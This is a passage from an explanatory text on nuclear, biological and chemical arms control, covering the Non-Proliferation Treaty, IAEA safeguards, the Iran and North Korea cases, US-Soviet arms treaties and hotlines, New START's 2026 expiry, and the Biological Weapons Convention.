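Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Reactors were spreading too. In 1953 President Eisenhower had proposed that the nuclear powers share civilian technology, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna to promote nuclear energy and check that it stayed peaceful.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. It divides the world by date: a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The main articles are short:

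- Articles I and II forbid the nuclear states to hand over weapons or help others make them, and forbid everyone else to receive or make them.
- Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- Article IV affirms every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline.
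- Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Its original term was 25 years, and members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

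The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed largely because it did not require nuclear-armed states to give up any weapons. Trager argues more generally that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Most other members had no weapons programme to abandon, and each gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build weapons. Inspection was also easier to accept because civilian nuclear plants hold few other military secrets. A government that feared being trapped had the option to withdraw under the treaty's terms.

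### Superpowers, allies and suppliers

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty together. They were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, where the United States had troops and the Soviet Union sent supplies, but neither wanted many more nuclear states. The Soviet Union was especially afraid of a West German bomb. The talks moved forward once the United States dropped its proposal for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several allies, including West Germany. In August 1967 the two countries presented identical drafts.

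Coe and Vaynman have described this arrangement as collusion, in which the strongest states exempt themselves from a rule and enforce it on the weak. China's official press said much the same in 1968, when it called the treaty a fraud hatched jointly by Washington and Moscow. There is good evidence for this view. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, both pressed South Africa, and the test did not take place. (South Africa built six bombs anyway, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.)

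Collusion between the two superpowers does not fully explain the treaty. Ireland, which belonged to neither bloc and had no plans for a bomb, had been urging the United Nations since 1958 to adopt a rule against the spread of nuclear weapons. Such a rule may also suit a small state that does not want nuclear-armed neighbours.

Alliances also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, if necessary with nuclear weapons, so that they could feel safe without their own, and it could threaten to withdraw that promise. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and was buying a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the alliance was at stake, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up the plant the following year. The treaty gave the officials a standard to hold South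 Korea to, but the pressure came from the alliance.

In 1974 India showed that sharing civilian nuclear technology could help a country build a nuclear explosive. Its device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not broken the treaty, because it had never joined. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. Since 1992 they have required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 the United States persuaded them to exempt India, which annoyed states that had accepted the full rules. Export controls can make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but a determined government may still find a seller. They did not stop the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and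 North Korea.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. For a non-nuclear member of the treaty, the process runs as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the Agency the design of each plant. The older rule required the design at least 180 days before the plant first received material. The present rule requires it as soon as the government decides to build, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) explains.
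2. Each plant keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. The operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is physically there. Engineers call the difference "material unaccounted for".
3. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents, and cameras record activity around fuel ponds and stores.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that can reveal undeclared work.
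5. The Agency then draws a conclusion about the state. If it finds serious problems, its 35-member Board of Governors can declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, which is why the seals and cameras matter so much.

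The Agency judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. Plutonium is easy to guard at an ordinary power station because it is held in spent fuel assemblies, which are about four metres long, dangerously radioactive and can be counted by inspectors. Each contains perhaps 5 kg of plutonium, so anyone diverting a significant quantity would have to take two.

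Plutonium is much harder to account for at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves the fuel assemblies and turns them into liquids and powders. Suppose a plant handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which 1%, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. A standard error of 1% in the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with false alarms in only 5% of balances, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error. That is 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the Agency's measure. With monthly balances and the same percentage error, the detectable loss falls to 22 kg a month, still nearly three significant quantities. In addition to accounting, such a plant needs cameras, instruments in the pipes and inspectors who are nearly always present.

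Some critics think the 8 kg threshold is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and modern designs can use less. A lower threshold would make each of these detection problems worse.

### What Iraq hid and how North Korea left

Before 1991, Iraq was a treaty member whose declared nuclear material passed regular inspections, but nobody checked whether the declaration was complete. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent years on a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at the site they had been visiting.

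In 1997 the Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol to deal with this. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take samples there. More than 140 states have brought it into force. It is voluntary, however, so a government that is hiding something can decline it, and declining raises suspicion but does not prove wrongdoing.

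Inspectors caught North Korea using older methods. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The Agency's laboratories analysed samples and found that North Korea must have done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

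The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb. The Agency had detected the deception about ten years before the deal collapsed, but other governments had no punishment that they were willing to use and that the regime feared enough. North Korea had also acquired its nuclear skills while it was a member of the treaty, and Article X let it announce its withdrawal and keep them.

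### From Kennedy's forecast to nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had tested the bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since 1968, more states have considered building a bomb and abandoned the idea than have built one. Sweden dropped its plans around the time it signed the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s.

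Kennedy's number is a poor baseline for measuring the treaty's success. He was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, and such forecasts tended to count every country that could build a bomb, including several that had little wish to. The treaty also operated alongside alliances and export controls, so it does not deserve all the credit. (The later discussion of treaty studies covers researchers' attempts to separate its effect statistically.) I suspect it helped most in countries whose leaders were divided. It gave opponents of a bomb an argument, inspectors who could reassure neighbouring countries, and a rule that their country would have to break in public.

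Trager notes another dispute, over whether sharing civilian nuclear technology has led states to seek bombs they would not otherwise have sought. India's reactor supports the critics of sharing. Defenders can reply that most countries that received such help never built a weapon, and that the offer of help was part of why they accepted inspections. This reply is less convincing for enrichment. The consultants of 1946 wanted no government to own an enrichment plant, but the treaty lets a member have one under inspection, so a state can lawfully come quite close to a bomb.

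Many non-nuclear states complain most about how little has been done under Article VI, the treaty's disarmament provision. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the cuts were made by the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, partly under bilateral agreements. All five recognised nuclear states are modernising their forces, and none has set a date for giving up its nuclear weapons.

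### The Review Conference of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without one, as had those of 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

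The United States then proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed this, according to the United Nations account. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran also opposed it.

The text had already become much weaker as successive drafts lost passages on the urgency of disarmament, no first use of nuclear weapons and human control over them. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. This is new evidence for the collusion view, since the United States, Russia and China could cooperate to keep their own obligations vague even while publicly accusing one another over arsenals and nuclear testing.

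Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, called the conference a monument to nuclear complacency. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, wrote that support for the treaty remains strong in words but weak in action. The next conference is due in 2031. By then, at least 21 years will have passed since members last agreed on a final document.

Still, a failed conference does not change any state's legal obligations, and it is weak evidence of whether states will stay in the treaty. The 1990 conference also ended without a final document, yet within two years South Africa, China and France had joined. Iran is a more serious test because inspections there have largely stopped.

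### Iran since the bombing

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on giving early notice of new plants. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

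In September 2025 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's uranium. A second American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June and September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

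The missing uranium worries them most. Just before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and it had verified all but 8 kg. A "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Ynet's *Iran increased stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons-grade levels* (2025) puts this at about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran therefore had enough for ten bombs, if it enriched the material further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the Agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but the Agency cannot say where the rest is or how much survived. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

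On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Council imposed sanctions after a similar report in 2006. This time the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts no action, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto a resolution. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto in such cases. That might not have helped much, though, since Russia and China would still have had to enforce a decision they opposed.

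Iran's ambassador to the Agency says the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. At the end of November the head of Iran's nuclear programme argued that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

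Iran has a real security problem, because a full account of where the uranium is would satisfy the inspectors but also show Israel and the United States where to strike next. That argument is much weaker for the ten other facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, and Iran shut inspectors out of those too. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The Agency has suggested that inspectors return in small steps.

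Iranian legislators have meanwhile drafted bills to leave the treaty. The chairman of parliament's security committee says they could pass quickly once the leadership decides, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Supporters of leaving can point out that Iran stayed in the treaty and was bombed, while North Korea left, built a bomb and was not bombed. The comparison omits another deterrent, North Korea's ability to shell Seoul. But a government that accepts the comparison may conclude that a bomb would protect it better than inspectors have. If Iran leaves, its safeguards agreement will lapse, and inspectors will lose their right to visit even Bushehr.

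## Arms limits and emergency channels between nuclear rivals

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came close to war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through diplomatic channels that delayed some messages by many hours. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets intended. Within ten months the two countries agreed on a direct line between their capitals and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

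Over the next five decades they limited their missiles and warheads and set up more ways to warn each other. The limits have all expired or collapsed, but much of the warning system still works.

### The hotline

Diplomats had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, without success. The Cuban missile crisis suddenly made the idea attractive to both governments, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). The United States proposed it again in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and a teletype link opened on 30 August. The United States wanted to reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

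The hotline is an incident channel, a standing line for one government to warn another of an accident or attack that might be misread. A government that detects an unexplained explosion may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack, and a prompt explanation could stop it from retaliating by mistake. The American strategist Thomas Schelling thought communication would also be essential to limiting or ending a war. Later analysts doubted the line would survive long enough in a nuclear war to be useful.

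Leaders have also used the hotline to make threats. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages. President Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin answered that Israeli forces were still attacking Syria, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson then moved the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because of the hotline and partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

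The hotline is still good evidence that a frightening crisis can produce an agreement. The two governments accepted it after the crisis, having failed to agree on it before, though long-range missiles had also shortened the time for decisions in the meantime. But the hotline did not require either side to give up a weapon or reveal a secret, both of which a test ban would have required.

### How many inspections a test ban needed

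In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the predicted force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes how public alarm grew as people learned that fallout reached every region of the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

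The negotiators could not agree on how to detect cheating. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. TIME's *world test ban chronology* records that in 1960 the Americans suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their number to seven, while the Soviet Union would consider two or three.

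The Americans had a real reason to want more than three visits, although the remaining gap looks trivial. Suppose that 100 tremors a year look suspicious, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. With three visits, they have a 27% chance of catching at least one test. The chance rises to 53% with seven visits and 90% with 20. Inspectors could improve these odds by going to the most suspicious sites first.

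Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying. This was another instance of the tradeoff between transparency and security, and the two sides looked for a technical way around it. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists endorsed "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that could record tremors without foreign inspectors. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the boxes could not replace inspections because scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes.

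A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed it informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing Dean had offered two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

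The negotiators then left underground tests out of the proposed ban, which removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. In ten days they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea.

Verification explains which tests the three governments banned, but not why they acted in 1963. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered an atmospheric test ban without inspections in September 1961, but the Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, turned it down. By the summer of 1963, the Cuban crisis had passed, protests against fallout had continued, and the nuclear powers had just finished a great deal of testing, with 178 tests in 1962 alone. All three made a ban easier to accept, but the record does not show which mattered most.

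The ban also did little to constrain the weapons programmes. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it in return for vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The ban greatly reduced fallout, although France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. Kimball and Boese think that this success weakened the campaign for a full ban, because the most visible part of the arms race had disappeared. Governments completed a comprehensive test ban treaty only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

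### Limits from 1972 to New START

By the early 1970s, satellites could count missile silos and submarines without anyone crossing a border. The two superpowers could therefore limit the launchers of long-range missiles, and later treaties added inspections:

| Agreement | Main limits | How the parties checked | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (1972) | About 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
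| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and resident inspectors at a factory in each country | United States left in 2019 |
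| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and twelve kinds of inspection | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in 2026 |

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Engineers had already learned to fit one missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets, so a government could comply fully with the limit and still multiply the number of targets it could destroy. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the Soviet SS-18 later carried up to ten. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls the failure to limit such warheads one of the most glaring lapses of the period. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from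 roughly 40,000 in 1972 to about 70,000 in 1986.

The two countries went further under the INF Treaty, destroying 2,692 missiles by 1991. Wolfsthal stresses that these missiles had left little time for decisions. American missiles in Europe could reach Moscow so quickly that Soviet commanders had to be ready to fire with little or no warning, which made an accidental war more likely. Removing both sides' missiles gave leaders more time to check whether an alarm was false.

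START I and New START limited warheads, which satellites cannot count inside a missile's nose. A New START inspection of a missile base worked like this:

1. The inspecting country named the base at short notice.
2. The host declared how many warheads each missile there was carrying.
3. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose and put covers over the warheads.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that one of them was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.

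The inspectors learned the number of warheads without seeing their design, so the procedure largely avoided the tradeoff between transparency and security. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty. The warhead count was not exact, though, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

The world's stock of warheads has since fallen to roughly 12,000, but the treaties account for only part of the decline. They mainly limited deployed long-range weapons, and a government could usually store the warheads it removed. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or any inspection. The Soviet Union broke up that December, leaving Russia with an arsenal it could not afford. The steepest cuts came when the rivalry was fading, so it is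 hard to say how many of them the treaties caused.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Governments that sign the same treaty may want different things from it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different view of what causes war. People who blame arms industries and the militarism around them seek disarmament, and value even a small treaty as a step towards it. Others think certain weapons make it tempting to attack first, and seek stability by limiting them. A third group blames aggressive states and wants treaties that give peaceful states a military advantage.

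The ABM Treaty served all three purposes. The argument for limiting missile defences is that they can make attacking first more tempting. A country with defences could destroy many of its rival's missiles by attacking first, and might then hope to shoot down the few that were left. Its rival, fearing this, might fire first in a crisis. If neither country can defend its cities, neither has much to gain by attacking.

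Some of President Nixon's officials made this argument, but his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, did not. They expected American electronics to produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could, and they wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved only the first phase, of two sites, and only with the vice-president's casting vote. Laird and Packard then favoured strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the number of sites that Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they pressed for a ratio of four American sites to one Soviet. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

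Laird's side still won the right to keep a base, continue research and withdraw from the treaty. In the 1980s, disarmament campaigners also supported the treaty because they thought neither country would make deep cuts in its missiles if the other could build defences.

This history makes a treaty weaker evidence that rivals share a fear. Laird and Packard wanted a missile defence, not common restraint, but they could not get the money for it, so they used the treaty to hold back the Soviet Union. The officials who cared about stability acted partly from fear of nuclear war, and the treaty depended on support from both groups. Maurer can show this for Washington because the American records are open, but there is much less evidence about Soviet motives.

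### Warning a rival

In 1971 the two superpowers agreed to route the hotline through satellites and to use it to report accidents and military activities that the other side might misread. In 1987 they agreed to add nuclear risk reduction centres, offices in each country staffed around the clock to handle routine messages such as notice of a missile test. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to reassure Moscow that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026).

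Accidents at nuclear power stations can also cause alarm abroad. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted two conventions. Under the Convention on Early Notification, a government must promptly tell the Agency and the countries at risk about an accident that could endanger people abroad, including when and where it happened. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask for help and how others should respond, but does not oblige them to help. More than 120 states have joined each convention.

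Five months is very fast for a treaty, and the hotline took about as long from the American proposal to the signing. Warning arrangements are easier to agree on than arms limits because nobody gives up a weapon, and because the sender decides what to reveal, so the tradeoff between transparency and security hardly arises. The two sides also usually want the same thing, since a government gains nothing if its missile test is mistaken for an attack. This is close to what Barrett calls coordination.

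A government may still keep quiet out of embarrassment, as the Soviet government did about Chernobyl. The notification convention leaves some room for this, because the government responsible for an accident judges whether the accident matters to other countries. The convention also does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily.

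A state can also use an emergency channel as leverage. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that the more Americans stress the importance of their hotline with Beijing, the more useful it becomes for China to show resolve by not answering.

### How the limits ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and in 2019 it left that treaty. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, and Russia followed the next year.

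New START, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. He later offered to keep observing them after the treaty expired. According to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned down the offer and made no attempt to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired.

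The nuclear danger remained, but the war in Ukraine destroyed much of the trust that was left. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, American sceptics say that Russia and China do not keep agreements, while others point out that the United States has itself abandoned several, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

China's growing arsenal also makes a treaty between the United States and Russia harder to sustain. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none. Not all American officials demand that many, but even a milder demand leaves less room for an agreement. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts, because its arsenal is much smaller than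 theirs.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint declaration. Nuclear weapons come last of its four numbered points, after United Nations reform, petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Global Times' *Full text* (2026).

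The declaration contains no weapons limits, freeze, verification or start date for the talks, and it does not mention a successor to New START. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called at the meeting for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, but the declaration does not establish any.

It is also weaker than what the same countries said before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985. The United States, Russia and China repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, when they also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and soon began making nuclear threats, so repeating the sentence does not seem to restrain governments. The five powers have also been holding a dialogue since 2010, without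 tangible results on arms control.

One reason to take the meeting more seriously is that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals first, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, however, Trump told Fox News that China was asking the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up, so Beijing may not have dropped the demand. The two governments last held formal arms control talks in November 2023, after which China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

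The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) considers advance notice of missile launches a feasible first step. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, so only the American-Chinese one is missing, and China gave advance notice of two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A harder step would be for all three countries to keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that number anyway, so the limit would be easier for it to accept but would restrain it very little. Arms Control Today instead recommends a freeze on the size of all five powers' nuclear forces, which would restrict China more because its forces are growing fastest.

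### Whether rivals can limit their weapons

Sceptics think that such proposals misread the rivals' aims. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to overturn it. He thinks they build weapons for that purpose and that negotiators cannot dissuade them. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control works best when it is needed least. Britain and France, for example, would readily sign a treaty with the United States, but there is no need for one. As evidence, Trachtenberg cites the build-up of Soviet missiles after the ABM Treaty and a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating.

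Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House, accepts that Russia has cheated, but argues that negotiators of a good treaty expect cheating and make sure the other side can detect it early enough to respond. He argues that verification kept Russia from gaining a clear military advantage from its violations. He adds that in 2020 Russia was still fully complying with New START, which gave the United States information it could not get otherwise. He thinks it unfair to reject arms control for being imperfect, since deterrence and military planning also carry risks.

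The history of the INF Treaty partly supports each of them. The United States caught Russia's violation, as Wolfsthal would expect, but five years of protests did not reverse it, and leaving the treaty did not remove the Russian missile. But inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the episode is little evidence of whether Russia would have cheated with inspectors present.

Trachtenberg's main argument overstates how much rivals must agree on before they can limit arms. Two states with opposing goals can both prefer a limited arms race to an unlimited one, especially if each fears an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972, during the Vietnam War. But Gray's saying fits the history better than defenders of arms control usually admit. The 1972 limits left room for a huge increase in warheads, and the deep cuts came only after Gorbachev had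 begun to end the Cold War. Even Trachtenberg favours regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, as long as it doesn't become a negotiation.

Weisiger doubts that another crisis would bring the rivals back to serious talks. The Cuban missile crisis persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev that the lack of an agreement could be catastrophic, and nothing since has frightened leaders as much. In 1983 Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for an attack, but Weisiger sees no clear evidence that such false alarms made governments more willing to negotiate. A nuclear crisis over Ukraine might instead convince Russian leaders that threats work and that they gain by keeping the Americans uncertain about their arsenal.

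## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Governments have restricted biological and chemical weapons more than nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have limited but kept. Biological weapons spread disease or use toxins from living things, and chemical weapons use poisons such as nerve gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of both in war, but governments could still make them, and many reserved the right to use them if attacked with them first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also ban possession, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

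### Nixon's decision of 1969

In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army site in Utah that was testing nerve gas, and critics were objecting to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

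On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Time's *Defense* reported that he overruled his generals on biological weapons but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. In February 1970 he added toxins to the ban.

The American biological weapons programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work when Nixon gave it up, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Officials doubted that the weapons would be of much use in a war. They spoiled in storage and took days to act, and nobody could be sure how far a disease would spread. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap means of mass killing would help poorer states more than rich ones.

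The review, which a veterans' website has posted as *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (2013), wrongly claimed that no one was known to have used biological weapons in modern times, whereas it said armies had used lethal chemicals in four conflicts. Japan had spread disease in China during the Second World War, and American officials had afterwards obtained its research in return for not prosecuting the scientists. The mistake made biological weapons seem even less necessary to an army.

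### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the summer of 1969, and Nixon backed it. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped that demand in March 1971. The superpowers presented identical drafts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. All but eight states have since joined.

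Members promise never to make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. Analysts call this the general purpose criterion. As CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, it extends the ban to pathogens and toxins that nobody has yet discovered. A list of forbidden organisms would have missed these, and it would also have hindered medicine, because a vaccine factory may need the same bacteria and tanks as a weapons plant. But under this criterion the equipment itself can be lawful, so an inspector has to prove what its owner intends to do with it. The American consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid this difficulty with atomic energy.

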